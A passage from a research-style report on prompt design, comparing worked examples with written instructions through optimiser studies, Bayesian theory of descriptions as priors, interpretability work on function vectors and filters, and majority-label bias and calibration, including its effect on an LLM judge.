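| GPT-3.5, 11 tasks | 59.0 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 26 tasks | 75.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.8 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 72.3 |

Example search alone beat instruction search alone in every comparison. Instruction search still improved accuracy in most cases, but generally by less once the prompt had good examples. On the 26 tasks tested with PaLM 2, it added 7.8 points without examples and 4.4 with them. On MMLU, it added 4.0 points without examples but lowered accuracy by 0.4 with them. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the exception, gaining about 3 points either way.

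Searching for both an instruction and examples used twice the budget, but this does not account for its lead. When Wan and colleagues split a single budget on PaLM 2, with 8 evaluations for the instruction and 24 for the examples, accuracy was 76.4%, close to the 77.3% reached with the doubled budget. Example search alone, with its budget halved, was also slightly more accurate than ProTeGi with three random examples, at 71.5% against 70.8%.

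One appendix table in the paper shows a larger gap for Gemini 1.0 Pro on 11 tasks, with averages of 69% for instruction search, 78% for example search and 78% to 80% for both together. The 69% is unreliable because the individual scores in that column average 63% and are identical to those for GPT-3.5 with APE elsewhere in the paper. The example search figures do match Gemini's other results.

An instruction that helped in a prompt without examples did not always help once examples were added. On PaLM 2, PromptAgent's instructions scored 65.7% alone, compared with 60.3% for the starting instruction, but with examples chosen by search the two scored almost the same, at 72.8% and 72.9%. Anyone who plans to use examples should therefore test instructions with the examples in place.

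### Why the examples did so well

The examples helped partly because the model copied their method. In one task, seven people swap partners or presents several times, and the model must work out who ends up with what. PaLM 2 scored 38% with a plain request to work step by step, and about 52% with ProTeGi's longer instruction, which told it to track several pieces of information over time but didn't specify how. With the plain request and three examples found by search, it scored 86%. Each example wrote out what both people had before and after every swap, and the model did the same for new questions.

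Instructions found by search also carried over less well to new questions. On MMLU, which has small development sets, instruction search improved development accuracy at least as much as example search did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test questions. With only 5 or 10 development questions for each BIG-Bench task, ProTeGi did no better than the starting instruction, while example search lost little accuracy.

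Some of the gain from instruction search came from examples. On an adjective-ordering task, ProTeGi's best instruction scored 84.5%, but it contained four solved questions, apparently copied from the second model's critiques. Accuracy fell to 71.0% when Wan and colleagues removed these questions, but only to 80.5% when they kept the questions and removed everything else. They often found such examples in high-scoring instructions, so the "instruction search" column probably overstates what instructions alone contribute.

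On the other hand, the tasks favoured examples in one respect, because a BIG-Bench Hard question usually states its own task, as in "Which statement is sarcastic?". The starting prompt did not describe the task, but it did specify the answer format. An instruction could therefore add mostly advice on method, which a worked solution conveys well. In the shop's prompt from earlier in this report, by contrast, a customer's message does not show that it should be sorted into categories.

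### Later optimisers that change only instructions

The results in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) are more favourable to instructions. GEPA is an optimiser in which a model reads records of failed and successful attempts, including reasoning and tool output, describes in plain language what went wrong, and revises the instruction. The optimiser keeps several good versions that succeed on different cases, and it adds no separate set of examples. On Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini, it beat MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and examples together, by more than 10%.

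This shows that searching over instructions alone can do at least as well as a search that includes examples. It does not show that examples are no longer useful, because the two optimisers also differ in how they search. GEPA learns from written explanations of each failure, whereas MIPROv2 relies mainly on scores. A cleaner comparison would give GEPA's search the option of adding examples and measure the difference. GEPA's instructions might also contain solved cases or facts from the training questions, as ProTeGi's did. An ablation like the one Wan and colleagues ran on the adjective task would show how much those contribute.

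In the 2024 study, example search beat instruction search by 9.9 points on Gemini 1.0 Pro but by only 2.0 on the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but stronger models might rely less on examples to carry out a method that an instruction describes.

### Turning examples into an instruction

If examples and instructions carry much of the same information, a model should be able to write an instruction from examples, a task called instruction induction. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) showed models a few input-output pairs from each of 24 simple tasks and asked them to write the instruction that would produce those outputs. They scored each instruction by how well a model performed the task given only that instruction. Instructions from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow requests, reached 65.7%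 of the score of human-written instructions, compared with 9.8% for those from the original GPT-3.

An instruction that a model writes from examples can describe a task correctly and still be a poor prompt. When Wan and colleagues started APE from such instructions, PaLM 2's average accuracy was 56.7%, below the 60.3% for "Let's think step by step." The instructions may have described the tasks better, but the model tended to answer without working through the problem. They left out the method, which worked solutions would have shown.

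Inferring instructions from examples can also serve as training. Yin and colleagues rewrote their task definitions as short forms with entries for the input, action and output, which raised T5-XL's score on 119 new tasks from 54.1 to 55.6. When they also trained the model to write those entries from two examples before its main training, the score rose to 56.1. This second gain is small, but both smaller models they tested improved as well.

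Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, had a model summarise many solved examples in a short text, or cheat sheet, and used it in place of the examples. On difficult reasoning tasks, the cheat sheet did as well as the full set or better, with far fewer tokens in the prompt. It also matched a method that picks the most relevant examples for each query, without needing that step. A single summary should work best when one set of rules covers most queries. It seems less suitable for tasks such as the Kalamang translations, where each query needs particular words that a short summary would have to leave out.

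Another way to condense examples is to select a few of them. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, Wan and colleagues got 80.4% when they put all of the model's correct development answers in the prompt, and 83.3% when they used only three of those answers, picked by random search. So a large set of examples can contain a lot that the model does not need, whether it is condensed into a text or a few cases.

### What examples leave out

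An instruction should still help when the examples fit more than one rule. The shop's example of the cracked kettle fits the rule "a broken product means FAULT", but it also fits "a request for money back means FAULT". The rules give different labels to a customer who wants a refund because she changed her mind, and one sentence of instruction settles which label is right. Results from Yin and colleagues are consistent with this argument. With two examples in every prompt, removing the explanations of the labels lowered scores by 13.2 points on classification tasks whose label names had appeared in training, and by 6.1 points on tasks with new names. They suggest that the same label, such as "yes", means different things in different tasks, and that the explanation lets a model tell these meanings apart.

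Instructions can also cover cases that no example shows, such as the shop's OTHER label. When Yin and colleagues removed the list of allowed labels, scores fell by 15.9 points on tasks whose label sets the model had not seen in training, but did not fall on other tasks. The model could evidently supply familiar labels itself but could not guess unfamiliar ones from two examples.

In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) changed a question-answering task so that the required format depended on the kind of answer, with different rules for people, places and dates. Searching for examples was the most useful step on most of their other tasks, but on this one the instruction mattered most. A handful of examples may miss one of the conditions, and even if they cover every condition, the model still has to work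 out which feature of the answer decides the format.

Constraints on behaviour are the third gap, and the evidence for them is more indirect. An example of a polite reply that promises no refund doesn't show that such promises are forbidden, since most replies wouldn't contain one anyway. A written rule can state the prohibition, but the model may still not follow it. Lou and colleagues note that models tend to overlook prohibitions, warnings and limits on the output when these are inside a long prompt.

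Accuracy can also be the wrong measure for such instructions. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, gave seven open models 300 medical questions and told them to work through eight headed steps, such as naming the best alternative diagnosis and saying what would change the answer. With a single copy of the instruction, about 90% of the answers passed automatic checks for all eight steps. Accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 60.9% without the instruction. Measuring only accuracy would have made the instruction look redundant, although it determined the form of most answers. The prompts had no examples, so the experiment does not show whether worked answers with the same eight headings would have had the same effect.

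When examples conflict with an instruction about behaviour, the model may follow the examples. On the sarcasm task, example search selected examples that gave the answer immediately, and PaLM 2 then answered new questions directly despite an instruction to work step by step. Accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, because working step by step does not help on that task. The same tendency would be a problem if the instruction had a purpose other than accuracy, such as making the model show its working for a person to check. The examples in such a prompt need to follow the instruction too.

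## Why can examples do the work of a description?

Examples may be able to replace a description because both give the model information about which task to perform. Bayesian inference, the standard statistical method for combining information from different sources, can be used to predict how useful a description is relative to a given number of examples. Language models match those predictions only under some conditions. Studies of the models' internal workings also suggest that they process descriptions and examples partly through different components.

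### Inferring a hidden rule

Suppose a company files every message in folder A or folder B by a rule that the model has to work out. A message either has or lacks each of six properties, such as requesting a payment or concerning travel. For each of two properties, the rule requires either that the message has it or that the message lacks it. Messages that meet both requirements go to A, and the rest go to B. There are 15 pairs of properties and four combinations of requirements for each pair, which makes 60 possible rules.

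A message filed in A eliminates 45 of the 60 rules, because only one of the four combinations for each pair of properties fits it, while a message filed in B eliminates the 15 that would have sent it to A. If a note states that messages in A must request a payment and that the other property is travel, only two rules remain, one that requires travel and one that forbids it. The best prediction for a new message is then the share of the remaining rules that send it to A.

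In Bayesian terms, the prior is the probability of each candidate rule before any examples. For each example, a Bayesian learner multiplies every candidate's probability by the probability of that example under the candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the examples would not affect a Bayesian learner, but it does affect real models.

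*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) summarises and extends a prominent line of theory that treats in-context learning as inference of this kind. In this theory, a model learns many tasks in training, and the examples in a prompt make one of them more probable than the others. Most versions of the theory cover only prompts made up of examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends it to descriptions by treating a description as a prior. The filing task comes from one of that paper's experiments.

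They characterise a description by its specificity and its reliability. Specificity is how little uncertainty the description leaves about the task, assuming it is about the right task. Reliability is the probability that it is about the right task. An outdated instruction can be highly specific but unreliable.

Nguyen and colleagues compare descriptions with examples using effective sample size, the number of extra examples that would lower a model's error as much as the description does. If a description and four examples give the same error as ten examples alone, the description is worth six examples at that point. They worked mainly with numerical tasks because they could set a description's specificity exactly, whereas the specificity of an ordinary instruction can't be determined from its wording.

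### What a description is worth when the task is one number

Their simplest task for language models is to predict the next number in a list, where the numbers already listed are the examples. The numbers vary around a hidden mean, w, with a standard deviation of 60. The description adds that w came from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 510 and standard deviation 30.

A candidate value of w becomes less probable as it moves away from the description's value, which we can call m, and as it moves away from the examples. The most probable value is the one that minimises

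(w − m)² / 2τ² + Σ(yᵢ − w)² / 2σ²

where τ is the standard deviation in the description, σ is the standard deviation of the examples, and the yᵢ are the n examples. At the minimum, the pull of the description equals the pull of the examples:

(w − m) / τ² = n(ȳ − w) / σ²

where ȳ is the average of the examples. Writing c for σ²/τ² and solving for w gives

w = (c·m + n·ȳ) / (c + n).

The description therefore has a weight of c/(c + n), and the examples have the rest. Here c is 60²/30², or 4. The average of two examples, 548 and 431, is 489.5. The best estimate is then (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) / 6, or about 503.

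If nothing else is known about the mean, the typical error of the estimate is σ/√n from n examples alone and σ/√(c + n) with the description. The description reduces the error exactly as much as c more examples would, so the effective sample size in this case is c. The table gives the values for c = 4.

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the description | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
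| Typical error, examples only | – | 60.0 | 42.4 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Typical error with the description | 30.0 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 13.4 |

In every column, adding the description lowers the error as much as adding four examples. But four more examples cut the error by more than half when the prompt has one example, and by only about a tenth when it has sixteen. A prompt component can therefore become nearly redundant even though it still contains the same information. Many of the earlier ablations show this pattern, such as the one in which foreign keys helped less as the prompt included more solved SQL questions.

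### Descriptions of more complicated tasks

Most tasks involve more than one unknown. Nguyen and colleagues' main theory covers linear regression, in which the hidden task is a set of d numbers. Each example gives d random inputs and one output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. Finding the hidden numbers is a little like working out the prices of five products from the totals of several mixed baskets. A description gives a guess for each hidden number, and c again measures the precision of the guesses in units of one example.

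The theory describes an ideal predictor, one that makes the best possible use of its information. The table shows how many examples each of four kinds of description is worth to that predictor when d = 5.

| Description | Worth before any examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Precise (c = 100) and certainly relevant | 106 | 103 |
| Precise (c = 100), with a 10% chance of being about the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
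| Precise (c = 100), but covering only 3 of the 5 numbers | 3.2 | 44.0 |
| Vague (c ≈ 0.52) but certainly relevant | 4.7 | 0.45 |

If little else is known about the task, a reliable description is worth about c + d + 1 examples when the prompt has none. The error is d/c from the description alone and d/(t − d − 1) from t examples alone, for t > d + 1, so the two are equal when t = c + d + 1. The c comes from the precision of the guesses. The d + 1 arises because random examples cover some combinations of the hidden numbers poorly, so a predictor without the description needs several more. Coverage improves as examples accumulate, and the value of the description settles at slightly less than c.

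Without examples, a description is worth much less if it may be about the wrong task. If it is relevant with probability p, its value cannot rise far above p²d, however specific it is. With p = 0.9 and d = 5, p²d is 4.05, and the exact limit is 4.7 in the researchers' setting, where the predictor has some prior knowledge of the hidden numbers. Increasing the precision from c = 1 to c = 100 raises the value of a reliable description from 5.9 examples to 106, but that of the doubtful one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

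The ceiling follows from the best way to use a guess that may be irrelevant. Without examples, the ideal predictor has no information on whether the guess is relevant, so it multiplies the guess by p, which removes at most a share p² of the initial error. Each of the first d examples removes about 1/d of that error, so the description can replace at most about p²d examples. The probability enters twice because the guess is right only with probability p and the predictor also scales it down by p. If the description's relevance were known, the ceiling would be pd, or 4.5 here. A similar ceiling holds for any prior with finite variance, not only normal ones, because a chance of 1 − p that the description is irrelevant leaves at least a share 1 − p of the initial error.

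Examples can then show whether the description fits. In the table, the precise but doubtful description and the vague but certain one start with the same value, but after 100 examples the precise one's value is about 180 times the other's. This is a practical reason to pair a questionable instruction with a few solved examples, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

A partial description can also become more useful as examples are added. Before any examples, nearly all of the error comes from the numbers the description leaves out, so being exact about the others hardly matters. In the researchers' calculations, a description of four of the five numbers was worth only 4.6 examples at first, compared with 106 for a description of all five. Once the examples have roughly determined the missing numbers, the description's precision matters.

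The filing task is the simplest case of this. A note that travel is one of the two properties cuts the list from 60 rules to 20, but a quarter of those 20 send any given message to A, the same share as among all 60. The note alone therefore doesn't help predict where a message goes. When the ideal predictor also had two filed messages, the note helped as much as 1.4 more examples, and with four it helped as much as 1.8. Many real instructions are also partial, in that they only fix an output format or settle one awkward case, so a test without examples could undervalue them.

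### An instruction that points to the wrong task

Tong and colleagues studied a related case, in which the instruction uses words that never appeared with the intended task in training. For instance, a user of Indian English might write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model trained on a lot of code associates the word with undoing a change.

In their theory, the model chooses among a finite list of tasks. An instruction that covers the whole prompt counts as one piece of evidence, however many times the prompt repeats it, while the evidence from examples grows with their number. Suppose, hypothetically, that the word "revert" makes the wrong task 100 times as probable as the right one, and that each example is three times as likely under the right task. Four examples multiply the odds of the right task by 81, which still leaves the wrong task slightly more probable. A fifth raises the factor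 to 243, making the right task more probable. As more examples are added, the probability of the wrong task shrinks exponentially.

The result is different if every example has its own odd instruction, because the misleading evidence can then grow as quickly as the useful evidence. Tong and colleagues also assume that the intended task appeared in the model's training. Their guarantee for misleading instructions applies to an idealised predictor, and to an actual model only as far as it behaves like that predictor.

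### Do language models weigh descriptions this way?

Nguyen and colleagues first trained small networks from scratch on the regression task. The networks came close to the ideal predictor. With c = 10 and reliable descriptions, for example, a description was worth 14.3 examples to the networks and 16.1 to the ideal predictor. However, networks trained with one irrelevant description in ten gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even when every test description was relevant, and so got only 60% of the possible value. How much a network relied on a description depended on its training, because nothing in the prompt showed how reliable the descriptions were.

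They then gave six language models the same 200 number-prediction tasks, with all the standard deviations included in each prompt. Five ran both with and without reasoning, the working that a model generates before its final answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran only with reasoning, because the researchers' set-up could not turn it off.

The next table covers the most specific descriptions, with a standard deviation of 10, so c = 36. Effective sample size is the median over prompts with one, two and four examples. The errors are for prompts with one example.

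| | Effective sample size, no reasoning | Effective sample size, reasoning | Typical error, no reasoning | Typical error, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 10 | 35 | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.8 | 35 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 2.0 | 35 | 32.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Alibaba) | 5.5 | undefined | 28.5 | 9.6 |
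| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 2.7 | undefined | 31.5 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | not run | 28 | not run | 27.0 |

Without reasoning, no model got a third of the possible benefit from the description, although the prompt contained everything they needed. With one example, the description's mean should have had 97% of the weight, so the right answer was almost the same as that mean. More examples sometimes made the answers worse. As the number of examples rose from one to four, the typical error rose from 15.2 to 18.4 for GPT-6 Sol and from 13.6 to 18.1 for Opus 4.6, while the ideal predictor's error fell slightly. The models moved too far from a precise description towards a few noisy examples.

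With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B nearly matched the ideal predictor, with typical errors within 0.3 of the ideal predictor's at every number of examples. The effective sample size is undefined for Qwen and gpt-oss-20b only because no number of examples alone, up to the 64 tested, brought their errors as low as the description did. gpt-oss-20b also made arithmetic mistakes in about 2% of its answers. Haiku 5.5 did badly with one example, partly because it skipped reasoning on some of those prompts, but with two examples its error was close to the ideal predictor's.

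The three open models (Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss) ran on different software or settings in the two modes, which may account for some of the gap between their results. Opus 4.6 shows the same gap, and its two runs differed only in whether reasoning was on.

A model could also have done well here by always relying heavily on the description, because the specific descriptions were accurate. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate means but stated the standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. The description's value to the ideal predictor fell from 34.6 examples to 13.7, and its value to GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14. So these models were using the stated standard deviation when they reasoned.

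Without reasoning, some models hardly used it. In a larger run of 2,000 tasks with one example each, gpt-oss-20b gave the description a weight of 0.53 when c was 1 and 0.49 when c was 36. The ideal weights are 0.50 and 0.97.

The researchers also tested GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 with descriptions that might be wrong. One description in ten was irrelevant, and the prompt gave that probability and the range of the mean if the description was wrong. A description was worth 5.0 examples to the ideal predictor, and nearly all of that value came from recognising when the examples contradicted the description. With reasoning, a description was worth 4.8 examples to GPT-6 Sol, 5.0 to Opus 4.6 and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was worth about 1 example to the two models that could run that way.

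### How far this carries over to ordinary prompts

These tests differ greatly from everyday prompting. The tasks are small and synthetic, and most of the descriptions give their precision as a number, whereas real instructions rarely indicate how exact or reliable they are. The models' answers also depended on how the prompt worded the precision. When the researchers replaced the full statement of the distribution with "give or take" or "±", Haiku 5.5 often just repeated the description's mean, even with reasoning. With c = 1 and four examples, it gave the description weights of 0.72 and 0.93, when 0.20 would have been right for the original wording. Neither phrase specifies an exact distribution, so there is no single correct answer, but most people write instructions in this looser way.

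A similar gap appeared when the prompt warned that the description might be wrong but said only that the mean was otherwise "unknown". At a stated reliability of 50%, GPT-6 Sol with reasoning gave the description almost the same weight whether the examples supported or contradicted it. When the prompt also stated the range the mean could fall in if the description was wrong, the weight the model gave the description followed the evidence almost perfectly.

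The filing task is somewhat closer to ordinary language, because its notes are written in words and the model has to work out which rules they allow. With reasoning and two filed messages, the specific note was worth 9.9 examples to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, compared with 11.4 to the ideal predictor.

GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had an even higher effective sample size, 13.5, but only because it learned so slowly from filed messages alone that a note was worth many of them. Its error with the note, measured as the squared error of its probabilities, was nearly five times that of the ideal predictor (0.130 against 0.027). Effective sample size compares a model with itself, so it needs to be read alongside an absolute measure of error.

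The theory also shows a limit of the earlier ablations. Nguyen and colleagues list four reasons why a description might have little influence: it contains little information, it may be about the wrong task, the examples already supply its content, or the model does not use it. The first three apply even to an ideal predictor. Measuring accuracy alone cannot distinguish the last two. Foreign keys added nothing to Codex's accuracy with sixteen examples. They may have been redundant, or the model may have given them too little weight once it had the examples. The 2023 experiments used models that answered without the kind of reasoning tested here, which makes the second possibility more plausible.

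### Function vectors

If a description and examples feed a single estimate of the task, one might expect to find a common representation of the task inside the model. Researchers have looked for one with function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each with many attention heads. A head carries information from earlier parts of the text to the current position by adding a list of numbers to the model's running internal state. A function vector is a list of the same kind that represents a whole task, and adding it to the state can make the model perform that task without any examples. The extraction works as follows:

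1. Run the model on many prompts that contain examples of one task, such as naming a country's capital. Keep the prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Make uninformative versions of the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples.
3. In the uninformative prompts, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Do this for every head.
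4. Find the small set of heads that raise it most across all the tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended this method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). A large model wrote instructions for each of 50 simple datasets, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each. Their uninformative prompts contained unrelated text or instructions for other tasks instead of shuffled answers. They compared the 20 most influential heads for instructions with the 20 most influential for examples, mainly in Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

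In the best models, adding a function vector from instructions to a prompt with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the influential heads for instructions were mostly different from those for examples. The two sets of 20 had 7 heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter models. That is still more than chance would produce, since the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

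Adding both vectors at once generally gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. The vectors may contain different information, but in some models and tests, adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both, so at least some of the gain came from a stronger push in the same direction. Davidson and colleagues left the relative size of the two effects to later work.

The heads also differed in how specialised they were. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by taking the heads identified for one kind of prompt and recording their outputs on the other kind. The heads identified for instructions were fairly useful for reading examples, more so than the heads identified for examples were for reading instructions. Instruction vectors were also much weaker in models before instruction tuning. They improved after each of two stages of that training in OLMo 2, an open model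 whose developers release its intermediate versions. Learning from examples thus seems to come with basic training, and instruction tuning appears to add another route to the task.

### The same information by different routes

These findings are compatible with the ablations, in which examples and instructions often replaced each other, because an ablation compares outputs, not the mechanisms that produce them. If a model could identify the capital-city task equally well from an instruction or from examples, removing either one would leave its accuracy unchanged, even if it used entirely separate heads for each.

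If the routes are separate, using examples and instructions together could also help even when both contain the same information, because each route could fail on different prompts. Separate routes might also explain why some models weighed descriptions badly without reasoning. To weigh two sources by their precision, a model has to compare them, and simply adding the outputs of different heads may not do that. Neither group tested this conjecture, and the two groups studied different models.

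The evidence for separate routes also has limits. Davidson and colleagues note that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not show none exists. The main models were all small, and the tasks were simple, such as looking up a fact. The study also left out a few classification tasks for which a short instruction does not convey the answer format. Examples and instructions may differ most on such tasks.

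### Examples as a filter

Another account of how examples work inside a model is that they remove information. In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a query alone puts the model in a state that mixes the answers to many possible tasks, and that examples filter out what is irrelevant to the intended task. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model might well produce "President" when the user wanted "Male".

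To test whether filtering could be enough, they inserted a small trainable filter into the model's internal state after a query without examples, and trained only the filter. Filters that kept as little as 0.7% of the state's dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. On film reviews, one filter reached 88% accuracy in Llama 3.2-1B. The state therefore already contained the information needed for the answer, and much of the problem was the other information in it.

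Half of the filter selects information from the state, and the other half turns it into an answer. After training a filter to answer "positive" or "negative", the researchers retrained one half at a time to answer "A" or "B" instead. Accuracy was 84% when they retrained only the output half and 0% when they retrained only the selecting half. The model therefore represents the content of the task partly separately from the form of the answer, though an example conveys both together.

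They then removed the filter and gave the model ordinary examples. As the number of examples grew, a larger share of the internal state fell within the dimensions that the filter had kept, and that share closely followed accuracy. Cho and colleagues also identified the attention heads responsible, which they call denoising heads. Switching these heads off reduced accuracy substantially, and almost to zero when the correct label did not appear in any of the examples. A well-known explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads, which copy an answer from a similar earlier case. Copying cannot produce a label that is not in the prompt, so some other process must also be involved.

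The filter resembles the Bayesian account, in which evidence removes candidates from a list. Filtering would also explain why an instruction can replace examples, since an instruction could remove the same alternatives. But the experiments compared examples with a bare query, so they do not show whether instructions work this way. The bare query also partly explains the near-zero starting point. A query ending in "label:" does not reveal what the labels are, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected label out of all the words the model could produce.

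### Examples that show how to use the rest of the prompt

Sometimes a model does not use information that is in its prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied this with a puzzle in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each square of a hidden grid, such as 4 by 4, holds the name of a fruit. The prompt lists between 48 and 80 fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, then gives a few pairs that illustrate a move of two squares in one direction. The model must make the same move from another fruit. Earlier work had shown that models fail at this.

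Each example was a complete puzzle of this kind, with a walk, its pairs and an answer, but the fruits were in different places, so it gave no facts about the grid in the query. Accuracy still rose for three Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, on all five grid shapes, as the researchers added examples, up to 32. GPT-6.1 Terra, a stronger OpenAI model that had to answer without reasoning, passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples.

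Matsutani and colleagues then removed or randomized parts of the examples. Accuracy dropped substantially when the examples had only the pairs, more when they had the walks and pairs with random answers, and most when they had only the walks. The examples had to show a walk together with the pairs that matched it. In contrast, random answers did little harm on the established benchmarks described at the start of the report, probably because the models already knew those tasks.

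Much of the gain, but not all of it, came from a shortcut. On the 4 by 4 grid, the six pairs and the query mention 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that has seen enough examples could learn to choose among the remaining three. The Qwen3 models did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the walk in the query, which destroys the information about the grid. But shuffling clearly lowered accuracy for GPT-6.1 Terra and two other closed models. When the tested models answered with one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

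The researchers also looked for the grid inside the open models. A simple probe, trained to tell from the internal state which fruits were neighbours, worked equally well with any number of examples, including none, so the models had built a map of the grid even when they failed the puzzle. Adding examples changed where in the internal state the map was and how much the answer depended on it. Compared with erasing random directions of the same size, erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more with 16 examples than with none. This held in all 15 combinations of Qwen3 model and grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

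In this puzzle, an example mainly showed how to use facts already in the prompt. A written explanation might do this too, but the experiment did not test one, since none of the prompts explained that the list of fruits was a walk on a grid. The pairs themselves were needed because "two steps to the right" has no fixed meaning on a grid that could be rotated or reflected.

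## How does the mix of examples change the answers?

A model can work out the right task from its examples and still answer badly because it copies something else they have in common, such as a label that most of them carry or an unusual phrasing that they all use. Researchers have studied this mainly in classification, where they can easily count and change the labels.

### The pull towards the commonest answer

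Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four example sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They varied how many of the four were positive, then asked the model to label a set of sentences that was half positive and half negative. The model strongly favoured whichever label was more common among the examples, an effect called majority-label bias.

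The bias explains why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort texts into 14 topics, the model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often just repeated that example's topic. The bias also affects answers that are not labels. On factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the examples, when only 24.7% should have.

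Newer small models are still sensitive to the label of a single example. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested one-example prompts on textual entailment. An example in which one sentence follows from the other gave the best results in most cases. On one dataset, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave almost every query the same answer when given one example.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the bias mostly shifts the probabilities without changing their ranking. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" too high a probability for nearly every sentence, but the positive sentences still scored highest. Raising the threshold for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made GPT-3 94% accurate.

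Finding that threshold normally takes labelled data. Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability the model gives each label. An unbiased model should be undecided, but with two sentiment examples, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%.
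3. For each real query, divide the probability of each label by the figure recorded for it in step 2.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

If the same prompt gives a new sentence 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative", dividing gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, the procedure only moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

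The gains were large when the model was strongly biased. With four examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on sorting news by topic. With eight examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.0% to 82.0% on SST-2, while the larger model, already at 95.6%, fell to 95.3%. The choice of empty input also matters. In a one-example test on SST-2, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with the input "the" and to 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged three empty inputs to reduce this dependence.

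Calibration assumes that an undecided model should give every label the same probability. That is reasonable for a balanced test set but not for a shop where nine messages in ten are about billing. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bias changes whenever the examples do, so a single correction does not suit prompts that show different examples for each query. Repeating step 1 for every query solves this but adds calls to the model, so the paper proposes an estimate that takes less computation.

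### A judge that becomes lenient

Majority-label bias can also distort research results, because researchers often use one language model to grade another. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied a Llama-3.1-8B judge that compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers and output "Yes" or "No" for each. They kept 200 answers from each of two benchmarks fixed and changed only the four solved examples in the judge's prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers the judge accepted, with the consensus of human graders in the last column. Two of the example sets had two "Yes" verdicts each.

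| "Yes" examples out of four | One | Two | Two | Three | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 58.0 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 56.5 |
| MSVD-QA | 64.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 83.0 | 63.5 |

Three "Yes" examples made the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points higher than people's, but three "No" examples had no matching effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "Yes", so "No" examples only cancel that bias. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the balanced sets, where the judge showed no bias.

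Only one set had three "Yes" examples, and its different mix of question types could account for some of the jump. Prompts with a single example give some independent support, since they scored 5 to 7 points higher when that example was a "Yes", and one of the "Yes" sets had the usual mix of question types.

Balanced examples did not make the judge accurate. With one of the balanced sets on NExT-QA, it accepted 40 answers that people rejected and rejected 42 that people accepted. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its overall acceptance rate was close to that of people.

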